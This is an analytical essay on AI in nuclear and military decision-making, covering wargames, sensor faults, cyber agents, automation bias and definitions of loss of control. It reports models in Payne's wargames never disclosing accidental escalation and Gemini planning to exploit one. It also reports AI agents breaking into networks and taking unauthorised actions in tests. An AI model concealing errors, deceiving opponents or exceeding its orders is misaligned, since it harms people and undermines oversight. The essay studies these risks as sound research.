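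Since 2024 researchers have been able to use AI models as players in wargames. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results. Rivera and colleagues found that in games between invented countries, most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a prompt, or running the same one again, changed the models' decisions.

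In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several scenarios. Even models that recognised the risk of escalation could end up in spirals of move and countermove. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it covers only a few models and scenarios.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

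On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose their actions at the same time. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats seldom worked either, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. (These include threats and alerts as well as attacks.)

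Three of Payne's games illustrate why testing a system against itself can mislead. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland. The game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat to destroy cities. A force that had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have seen neither outcome. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain part of the difference.

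### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with an action one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was unintended, so to its opponent it looked like a deliberate attack or threat.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, or 86%. That figure mainly reflects the odds Payne chose and the number of nuclear-level actions, so it does not indicate how often real accidents would happen. At 10% per action, a game with 19 such actions has an 86% chance of at least one accident.

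After an accident, Payne's software privately notified the model and prompted it to consider telling the other side, but no model ever did. Some planned to exploit the accident. In one case, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and that it could use this reputation to secure territory.

The opponents interpreted accidents as signs of hostility. Payne calls this a well-known human error, blaming a person's character for something that circumstances caused. In this game, though, hostility was often a reasonable guess. Claude deliberately went beyond its announced intentions in most of its high-level actions, so a player who saw it do so had little reason to suspect an accident. Real forces would also have trouble recognising an accident if the side that made the mistake stayed silent.

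GPT-5.2 twice launched an all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In one game it chose a final warning with strategic weapons ready to launch, and the accident raised this by one rung. In the other it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident raised this by three rungs. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war in these games. In the main text he repeatedly writes that it did not, and gives the scores of the options it chose, so the main text is more reliable. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game.

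### What Payne's games can support

Twenty-one games are enough to show that such outcomes can happen, but too few to estimate how often. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested. No human players faced the same scenarios, so Payne's claim that the models used nuclear weapons remarkably often by historical standards lacks a fair comparison. Human players might also have used them often, knowing that nobody would die.

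Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900. Payne suggests that time pressure overcame restraint that the model had learned in training, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the players were told that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that defeat would destroy their country's political system. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the scenario cannot be fully separated.

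The scoring also rewarded escalation. In general, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that made a concession therefore usually lost territory, which may largely explain why the models did not make any. Real leaders can gain something from a concession, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did in the Cuban missile crisis.

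The games did not test machine speed either, because each turn ended only after both models had finished reasoning. The games therefore show how models might choose in a crisis, but not whether people could step in quickly enough.

### Asking the same question five times

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested eight AI models on 151 scenarios they had written about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country the model was advising and how threatening the situation sounded. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

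The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of these answers, depending on the model. Nuclear use alone made up less than 2% of any model's answers. It was far more common in Payne's games, partly because each game offered many chances to use a weapon. The games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. At a 2% chance per choice, just under half of such games would involve nuclear use. The rest of the gap between that and the 95% in Payne's games probably comes from Payne's scoring, from crises that built up over many turns, and from differences between the models.

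The models were less consistent than a military adviser would need to be. All five of a model's answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model gave at least one nuclear answer and at least one non-nuclear answer. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time but found that their order had little effect on escalation answers. A state that relied on such a model could not measure one fixed multiple, because the model's response to the same event could differ from one run to the next.

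The rate of nuclear threats and use also varied with the country being advised, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect differences between real nuclear doctrines, which the models sometimes cited, rather than prejudice. But a planner who tested a model only as an adviser to the United States could badly underestimate the rate when the model advises an opponent.

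The benchmark has no human comparison group. Each question ends after one answer, so the test leaves out negotiation, requests for more information and the other side's reply, and no feedback loop can form.

### Whether people and logistics would break the loop

Sceptics reply that wars unfold more slowly than software runs, because leaders make the important decisions, forces need fuel and ammunition, and governments can deliberately slow a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which Jensen also co-wrote, adds that most claims about flash wars came from literature reviews and illustrative games that had not tested them.

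CSIS ran an experiment in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They led a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a rival, Purple. Only half the groups knew how extensively Purple used AI. The crisis grew over three rounds from a stand-off to large conventional strikes.

Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' overall strategy in the first round, to which parts of Purple's network they targeted, or to how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. Both groups looked for ways to slow things down, mainly through diplomacy and better intelligence. Some players who knew about the AI proposed attacking its decision-making software to give people on both sides more time. In the third round, however, the players who did not know about the AI chose a significantly harder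 conventional response.

The experiment is good evidence that experienced officials want to slow a crisis, but weak evidence against flash wars. CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance, so nothing Green did could calm or provoke Purple, and the game had no feedback loop. The players also made every decision for Green, and no automated system acted on its own. With about 15 people in each group, the statistical tests would usually have missed any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. CSIS says it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

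CSIS also argues that an AI trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That could make a warning system less likely to raise a false alarm. But designers of missile warning systems worry most about missing an attack, so they may set them to raise the alarm on weak evidence.

Logistics is a stronger argument, at least for large wars. Tanks and ships cannot cross a border in milliseconds, and a battery that has fired all its missiles must stop. These constraints do more to limit how far a loop can go than to prevent one from starting. With both multiples at 1.2, the two sides would have taken more than 100 actions by the 16th step. If those actions were missile launches, a war would have begun before the loop ended for lack of missiles.

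Deliberate delay can work even if only one side adopts it. If a person must approve A's next action, the loop stops at A, however fast B's software is. But delay does not guarantee restraint. In RAND's game, people sank the submarine even though they had time to think first.

On balance, the sceptics are right that a major war is unlikely to go from nothing to full scale in seconds while people still have to order the large attacks. Their case is weakest in network defence, jamming and some missile defence, where software already acts before anyone can approve each step. A fast exchange there could blind a radar and kill sailors before leaders had made any decision. Leaders would then have minutes or hours to consider a crisis that neither side had meant to start.

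Either state in the strait could avoid this by programming its software to stop raising the power after three responses and call an officer. It would lose only some radio contact with its boats. But when a missile is half a minute from a warship, there may not be time to stop and call an officer.

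## How AI can affect nuclear decisions without controlling launch

A president who receives a nuclear warning has more time to think than a warship crew facing a missile half a minute away. But the president cannot see the attack and must rely on information from satellites, radars, analysts and advisers. AI can change that information without being connected to the weapons.

### From the sensor to the president

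*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists five functions of American NC3: detecting and assessing attacks, adapting nuclear plans, connecting the president with advisers, relaying the president's orders and directing the forces.

Suppose an enemy launches missiles. Within a minute or two, an infrared satellite detects the heat of their engines. Several minutes later, radars on the ground pick up the missiles as they rise above the horizon. Watch officers compare the satellite and radar data with each other and with intelligence reports, and judge whether the attack is real. If they think it is, senior commanders brief the president on a conference call and present a set of prepared responses. The president can choose one or none, and may have only about ten minutes to decide.

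AI could change the warning at four points along this route. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* states that parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), including early-warning sensors, already use simpler forms of AI, and that AI may spread to decision-support tools as confidence in it grows. NC3 has more than 200 components, and the memo does not specify which sensors use AI.

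| Step | What AI could do | What is known publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell a missile's heat from fires, sunlight and other sources | Simpler AI is already in some early-warning sensors |
| Data fusion | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture | Strategic Command wants AI for work of this kind; its use in nuclear warning is inference |
| Forecasts of enemy intent | Estimate whether the enemy means to attack | Researchers have tested models in simulated crises; use inside NC3 is inference |
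| Menu of options | Draft, rank or describe possible responses | AI already does this for conventional targeting; its use for nuclear options is inference |

General Anthony Cotton, who was then in charge of US nuclear weapons as head of Strategic Command, told a 2024 conference that AI could improve decisions, speed up data-sharing with allies and integrate nuclear with conventional operations. According to the memo, he also called for research on the cascading risks, emergent behaviours and unintended pathways that AI could bring into nuclear decisions, which is close to a description of interaction effects.

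A president could easily mistake an AI forecast of an adversary's intent for independent evidence of an attack. If the forecasting model uses the same combined data as the watch officers, a false detection will make it predict an attack too. The president then hears that the sensors show an attack and that the model predicted one, although both reports come from a single faulty reading.

A list of options can mislead leaders even when the warning is accurate. Software that ranks military responses might leave out the option of waiting five minutes for the radars to confirm the attack, because waiting is not a military response. Slovic and Lin (2026) also argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their mental blind spots.

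### What a human hold on the launch order protects

American nuclear forces follow what Hays calls the "always/never rule". The president must always be able to use the weapons exactly as ordered, and nobody must ever use them without the president's authorisation. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning does not break this rule, and the order would pass the launch crews' authenticity check because it did come from the president.

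Pledges of human control over launch, which a later section examines, mostly cover the order to launch. In 2025 Cotton also promised the Senate a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision. Human control is harder to achieve over the information than over the order. A person can approve a single order, but a picture of an attack combined from many sources may depend on thousands of small judgements about which signals to trust, too many for anyone to approve individually in ten minutes.

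An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how bad information can reach people who have full control over the use of force. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before the mistake was discovered.

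The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It also reports that the analyst misidentified the cargo, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the model. Biddle's title overstates the danger, since boarding the ship would have caused a serious dispute with China but not necessarily a war. The incident also happened outside NC3, and decisions outside NC3 usually leave people more than ten minutes to reconsider.

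### Two sensors with one shared fault

The main protection against a false nuclear warning is a second sensor that works differently. Sunlight on clouds can fool an infrared satellite, as it did in Petrov's case, but not a radar. If the same AI software interprets the data from both sensors, this protection could be lost through a common-cause failure, in which one fault in the software produces two false alarms that seem to confirm each other.

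An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. An attack is under way in 1 of every 10 million hours. Each of two sensors detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 hours. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is under way in a given hour, *d* the share of attacks that each sensor detects, *f* the chance of a false alarm from each sensor, and *s* the chance that a shared fault triggers both. When both sensors raise the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is approximately

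$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{both alarms}) = \frac{p\,d^2}{p\,d^2 + f^2 + s}$$

If the sensors are independent, *s* is zero. Over 10 billion hours, real attacks would then cause about 980 double alarms, and coincidence would cause about 10,000. A double alarm therefore means about a 9% chance of attack.

If the sensors share AI software with a fault that triggers both in 1 of every 10,000 hours, the fault adds a million false double alarms over the same period. The chance that a double alarm is real then falls to about 0.1%. A leader who still assumes that the sensors are independent will overestimate that chance by a factor of about 90.

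Testers who examined each sensor alone might even conclude that the shared software was an improvement. In the third row of the table, the software has the fault but also removes nine-tenths of each sensor's other false alarms. In the fourth row, each sensor has its own AI, which removes the same nine-tenths without adding a shared fault.

| Arrangement | False alarms from one sensor | False double alarms | Chance that a double alarm is real |
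|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors, no AI | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1 million hours | 9% |
| Shared AI with the fault | 1 in about 900 hours | 1 in about 9,900 hours | 0.1% |
| Shared AI with the fault, fewer other false alarms | 1 in 5,000 hours | 1 in about 10,000 hours | 0.1% |
| Separate AI for each sensor, fewer false alarms | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 million hours | 91% |

With the shared software in the third row, each sensor gives a fifth as many false alarms as it did without AI, but an interaction effect makes false double alarms a hundred times more common. The fourth row is the best argument for AI in early warning, because the same drop in each sensor's false alarms, without a shared fault, makes a double alarm about ten times more trustworthy.

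Warning staff would probably notice a fault that triggered both sensors every 14 months or so. A fault that appeared only in unusual conditions, such as heavy jamming or the launch of a new type of missile, could stay hidden until a crisis, when attacks are also more likely. If the chance of an attack had risen to 1 in 10,000 for that hour, a leader who assumed the sensors failed independently would take a double alarm to mean a 99% chance of attack. With the same shared fault, the true chance would be 49%.

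No public information shows whether any real nuclear sensors share AI software, but they might for ordinary reasons. One contractor could supply two sensors' software, or two contractors could build on the same model. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so they must train on test launches and simulations. Two separately built systems that learned from the same simulations could have the same gap. An enemy might also create a shared fault. The Federation's memo warns that poisoned training data or tampered code could plant hidden weaknesses, and that these could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

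### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share satellites, networks or other equipment, so that an attack on one also affects the other. The infrared satellites that warn the United States of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missiles. In a conventional war, an enemy would have reason to blind these satellites to weaken American missile defences. But American leaders would also lose part of their nuclear warning, and might conclude that this was the enemy's purpose.

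Weapons can also be entangled. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and the heat of its launch looks the same with either. Better AI for detection could not tell them apart, because the sensor data contains no information about which warhead the missile carries.

Entanglement also lets errors spread from conventional systems to nuclear ones. Integrating conventional and nuclear operations, as Cotton proposed, could help commanders notice that a planned conventional strike would hit an enemy's nuclear radar. It could also let a false track from a conventional system reach officers who are watching for a nuclear attack. Hays writes that many parts of NC3 used analogue technology and are only now becoming digital, which makes them faster and easier to connect but also exposes them to cyberattack. The Pentagon must also align this modernisation with its wider effort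 to link the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. These plans are public, but most information about how much data and software the nuclear and conventional networks share is classified.

### A cyber agent with a conventional target

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, The Intercept, 19 October 2026) describes documents on the US Army's plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme of AI agents that would attack enemy computer systems. The agents would navigate networks on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling a threat temporarily, disabling it permanently or deleting it. Army Cyber Command told potential contractors that the programme was primarily for offensive missions.

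Biddle calls the programme nascent, though the Army has picked a bid for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*). DefenseScoop reported that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, has said that people are responsible for all risk today and that the Army has not let any agents take risks on their own. A link between such agents and nuclear warning is therefore an inference from the plans and what is known about entanglement.

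In a hypothetical conventional war, one side sends an AI agent to disable the headquarters that runs its enemy's air defences. The headquarters receives radar tracks through a relay station, and the agent decides that shutting down the relay is the simplest way to do this. The relay also carries data from an early-warning radar to the enemy's nuclear command, but nothing the agent can see shows this connection. When the relay shuts down, officers at the nuclear command lose the radar's data and cannot tell whether the cause is a technical fault, the fight over air defences or the start of a nuclear attack.

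The agent succeeded at its assigned task, and its commander never chose to interfere with nuclear warning. A commander who approves only an agent's target does not decide how the agent reaches it. One of the experts Stanciuc quotes raised this kind of worry, saying that an agent may well hit its target, "But what path will it take?"

The agent could cause alarm without breaking anything. If the enemy's cyber-defence staff found it exploring the relay, they would have to guess why it was there, and spying on a nuclear network looks much like preparing to disable it. The discovery would raise the enemy's estimate of *p*, the chance that an attack is under way, and make the next false alarm more convincing.

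Human hackers can make the same mistake. Planners can give hackers or an agent a list of networks to avoid, but the list helps only where planners know which equipment is entangled, and states keep much of that information secret. An agent could also explore many more networks at once than a human team could, so it would have more chances to reach entangled equipment missing from the list.

The best current models can already break into a well-defended company network in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated network, without human help, in every completed run. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Constantin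 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute's paper *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the results do not reflect performance with cyber safeguards on, because the institute had switched them off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a set-up error gave the models a head start.

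Safeguards matter less for military use, because an armed force could ask a developer to remove them. An enemy would be watching its own networks, so the lack of defenders matters more. Nuclear networks probably also have fewer outside connections than a company's, but this is an inference because their designs are classified. At 15 hours per run, an agent that started after a missile launch would finish long after the missiles had landed. The more plausible danger is an agent that has already spent days inside entangled networks when a crisis begins.

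Agents also sometimes go beyond their orders. Biddle reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed tests in which their software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks. Agents also took unauthorised actions in an exercise by the AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given them internet access. Some tasks were misconfigured, but the institute found that this did not fully explain the agents' behaviour, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In the imagined war, however, the agent was following its orders when it interfered with nuclear warning, so training agents to be more obedient would not have prevented the interference.

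### How AI could reduce false alarms and buy time

AI could also make nuclear warning safer. The Federation's memo says AI could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other data, giving leaders more time. Suppose watch officers need eight minutes to assess an alarm and AI cuts this to three. A president who would otherwise have had ten minutes would then have 15, which might be long enough for the radars to confirm or contradict the satellites' warning.

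The president gains this time only if the government uses it for checking. The government might instead decide to launch its missiles five minutes sooner, to make it more likely that they get away. An enemy who feared that faster response might then make its own decisions faster, which could leave both sides with less time than before.

A third check that shares nothing with the first two would bring a clearer benefit. It could be a sensor with its own AI, built by different people and trained on different data. In the peacetime example with the shared fault, a double alarm meant a 0.1% chance of attack. If a third sensor, as accurate as the other two but free of the shared fault, also raised the alarm, the chance would rise to about 49%. If it did not, the chance would fall to about 1 in 100,000. In 1980, the direct satellite and radar lines that bypassed NORAD's faulty device provided this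 kind of independent check.

Besides reducing false alarms, AI could help officers by listing innocent explanations for a signal, searching old records for similar cases and identifying when two reports came from the same source. Both these benefits and the dangers are projections, because governments do not publish the false-alarm rates of their nuclear sensors, with or without AI.

### Whether secure second-strike forces matter more

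A false warning is dangerous partly because leaders fear losing their weapons if they wait. A state has a secure second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example. A leader who trusts such a force can wait to see whether warheads land before deciding what to do. On this view, it matters less if AI misreads a sensor, because no leader has to act on the reading.

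A simple calculation shows the strength of the argument. Let *q* be the chance that a warning is real, *W* the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* the loss from waiting if the attack is real. Launching on warning is better than waiting only if

$$q > \frac{W}{W + L}$$

If waiting would do a twentieth as much harm as a mistaken war, the threshold for launching is about 95% confidence that the attack is real. In the crisis example, a leader who wrongly assumed that the sensors were independent would be 99% confident after the double alarm and would launch. A leader who knew about the shared fault would be 49% confident and would wait. If secure submarines reduced the harm from waiting to a thousandth of the harm from a mistaken war, the threshold would rise to 99.9% and both leaders would wait, even though the first didn't know about the software fault.

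Nobody can measure *W* or *L*, and few leaders would do this calculation in a crisis. Surviving weapons are useless unless a surviving leader can send them an order, so the threshold depends on NC3 as well as on submarines. A president who expects to die or lose contact in the first strike may feel pressure to act on the warning even if every submarine is safe. The United States also keeps missiles in fixed silos, which an attack could destroy. States with small arsenals may have few weapons they can count on to survive.

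AI could also weaken second-strike forces. The Federation warns in a memo that if AI can detect or track other countries' nuclear forces, those countries may doubt that enough of their weapons would survive an attack, and may build more. Navies closely guard how well they can find submarines with AI, so predictions that submarines will no longer be able to hide are inferences.

If a state has secure nuclear forces and trusts them, they protect it from acting on a false alarm better than any improvement in warning software could. This is a strong reason to keep those forces secure, but a weaker reason to worry less about AI, because the protection depends on leaders believing that their forces are secure. A government that wrongly believed an enemy's AI had found its submarines would feel the same pressure to launch on a warning as a government with no submarines.

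## How people lose control while still approving decisions

A president who believed a false warning and ordered a nuclear launch would have broken no rule about human control, because a human gave the order. Similarly, a much more junior officer can approve every strike, with their name and the time logged each time, even though the outcome would have been the same without them.

A person who controls a system knows what it is doing, has time to judge, can change the outcome and has the authority to change it. Each of these can fail while people keep their place in the procedure:

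| What the person needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The officer at the invented air base did not know that the list of flight plans had disappeared |
| Time | The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute |
| Ability to change the outcome | In June 1980 an American command aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming |
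| Authority | Petrov's orders in 1983 were to report an attack, so he had to break them to call it a false alarm |

People can still make bad decisions when these conditions make control possible. The commanders who reportedly bypassed software warnings before the Minab strike had the authority to hold fire and a reason to do so.

The problem also affects systems that do not fire weapons themselves. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems and found that both change people's role in targeting. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore only part of the solution.

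### What counts as losing control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set the main definitions of loss of control side by side and found no agreed meaning. Most concern an AI system that people can no longer restrain. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from what people want instead. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The air base shootdown shows how much the choice matters:

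| Source of the definition | What loss of control means | Does the shootdown count? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus on AI safety research | Advanced AI operates outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No. Both programs were simple, and staff could switch them off the next day |
| RAND report on emergency preparedness | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, perhaps catastrophically | No. Neither program was general-purpose |
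| US Senate bill by Hawley and Blumenthal | An AI breaks its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, resists shutdown or is otherwise unpredictable in a way that harms humanity | Probably not. Both programs followed their instructions |
| Chin and colleagues | People can no longer set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | Yes. The staff wanted to protect friendly aircraft and failed |

Definitions of loss of control conflict on three points. Some writers think only an AI smarter than people could cause it, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some definitions refer to losing control and others to losing oversight, though a person can watch a system and still be unable to stop it. They also differ on whether people can recover. According to Stix and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery,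 while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way back. A government that used the stricter wording for incident reports might have nothing to report until it was too late to act.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scale helps stop officials from treating every glitch as a catastrophe. It works less well during a crisis, because it is based on severity and persistence, which nobody knows in the first ten minutes. For example, the loss of one transport plane would be a deviation unless it started a war.

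The definition from Chin and colleagues fits the approving officer best, because under it people can lose control without the AI gaining any. They list four conditions for control. People must be able to set and revise goals, and they need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity, including reaction time, to deal with whatever gets in the way. The aims of the parts must also fit the aims of the whole. Control exists at several levels, so a general may control a campaign while the officer who approves its strikes controls very little.

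Under this broad definition, an army that missed a recruitment target because its website crashed would have lost some control. The breadth is useful to engineers who want to find weak points early, but it makes the definition a poor basis for a law that triggers emergency powers.

### A headquarters that gets faster

In an invented example, a headquarters faces an enemy that launches attack drones from trucks. In January, analysts find six launch sites a day, and the officer who approves strikes has 40 minutes to review each site. That is enough time to study the images, call the crew watching the site and ask who else uses the road. Software then takes over the search. By December it proposes 40 sites an hour, which leaves the officer 90 seconds for each.

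A proper check still takes six minutes, so the officer can do ten an hour and approves the rest unchecked. Let *r* be the number of proposals per hour, *e* the share that are wrong, *m* the minutes a proper check takes and *k* the share of errors it catches. Once the officer is fully busy, the number of wrong strikes approved per hour is

$$E = e\left(r - \frac{60k}{m}\right)$$

Suppose one proposed strike in 100 is wrong, and an officer has time to check ten proposals an hour properly, catching 80% of the errors in them. At ten proposals an hour, the officer approves a wrong strike about once every 50 hours. At 40 an hour, if the officer approves the other 30 unchecked, it happens about once every three hours. Four times as many proposals lead to 16 times as many mistaken approvals. If the software's error rate were halved, there would still be eight times as many as before.

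The preceding numbers are made up, but the acceleration is real. In *Humanity's Last Order*, the military historian Lacey (2026) writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, and that adding the language model Claude made it ten times faster again. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that AI had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. Stanley presents this as a gain for human judgement, since Maven's engineers worked beside its users and built the tools around how people decide under pressure. The way the software presents information may well help human judgement, but it does not give people more time to decide.

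The shortest reported decision times come from Gaza. Lacey repeats a report that commanders early in the war had 20 seconds to decide on each target proposed by Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected militants. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft, citing the Israeli magazine +972, describes approvals that took a few seconds as rubber-stamping. The Israeli military has said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Even if the 20-second figure is right, it covers only the final decision, and other people may have spent longer on the target beforehand.

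### Why people accept the machine's answer

By the summer, the officer at the headquarters has seen the software be right hundreds of times. Checking its work seems to add nothing, so the officer begins to rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) is the best-known national security experiment on how people respond to AI advice. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

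Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most knowledge and experience. If this pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course could make staff worse at catching errors by removing their suspicion without giving them the knowledge to replace it. It may not hold, because the participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their answers. The AI also only labelled a picture, whereas a language model can give a persuasive argument as well.

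In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the task more like a strike. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether they showed enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is chance level. They had no way of learning that the robot was guessing, so some deference was reasonable. An officer facing a new system, or an old one in new conditions, may also be unable to tell whether its advice is reliable.

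Some of the better evidence on language models comes from medicine. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who diagnosed them with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had received 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Half of them were given advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. The sample is small, but these were professionals working in their own field, and their training did not protect them from the bad advice.

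None of these experiments tested military staff at work. Officers know their systems better than most participants did and are accountable for the results, which should make them more careful. But they are also more tired and hurried, and may have to justify a refusal to a superior.

### Lost skills, missing options and the enemy's pace

People who stop doing a task get worse at it. At the headquarters, half the staff joined after the software was introduced and have never found a launch site in a raw image. They could not do the six-minute check properly even if they had the time, so *k* has fallen as well.

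Direct evidence for this from targeting cells is hard to find, but there is some from hospitals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found a growth 28% of the time before it was introduced and 22% of the time afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between the patients could explain part of the drop. The drop appeared within months, and wars often last longer than that.

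Software also limits what a person can choose. The 40 proposals an hour are those left after the program discards thousands of parked trucks. The officer can reject a bad proposal but cannot choose a better one that the program discarded. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues that governments should study how AI shapes what commanders see and how quickly they act, as closely as they study the technology itself. It adds that filtering may reduce mental load and improve a commander's view of the battlefield. The same filter can limit an officer's choices and still help, because the officer could not check every truck in time.

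Filtering does lasting harm when nobody records what the software contributed. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that when the Pentagon was asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly killed civilians, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. An armed force that cannot tell whether AI was used cannot work out which approvals went wrong because of the software, so it cannot correct them.

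The last pressure to decide quickly comes from the enemy. At the invented headquarters, the enemy has noticed that its trucks keep getting hit and now moves them eight minutes after they stop. The officer asks for more time, and the commander answers that every delay lets drones through. Both armies might be better off if each took ten minutes over a target, but neither can see whether the other is doing so, and whichever slows down alone loses targets. Believing that an enemy is getting faster is enough to create this pressure. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators "We absolutely have to stay ahead" and named targeting cycles among the things that AI improves.

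One morning in December, the software labels a row of grain trucks as a launch site. The screen shows a map, the label and a confidence score of 97%. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and approves. Nobody at the headquarters decided to hand the decision to the software, and the written procedure has not changed since January.

### Whether war favours poorly controlled systems

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether wars other than those between great powers deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe. One of their three hypotheses is that such wars increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI. They call it the most speculative of the three and do not quantify it.

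Kempkey and colleagues suggest that war leads armies to deploy risky systems in conditions where people struggle to notice or fix a failure. Their first pathway is haste. If safety measures reduce speed or capability, an army under attack will be tempted to skip them. The researchers concede that armies also want weapons that behave predictably, and that the pathway depends on how large that reduction is.

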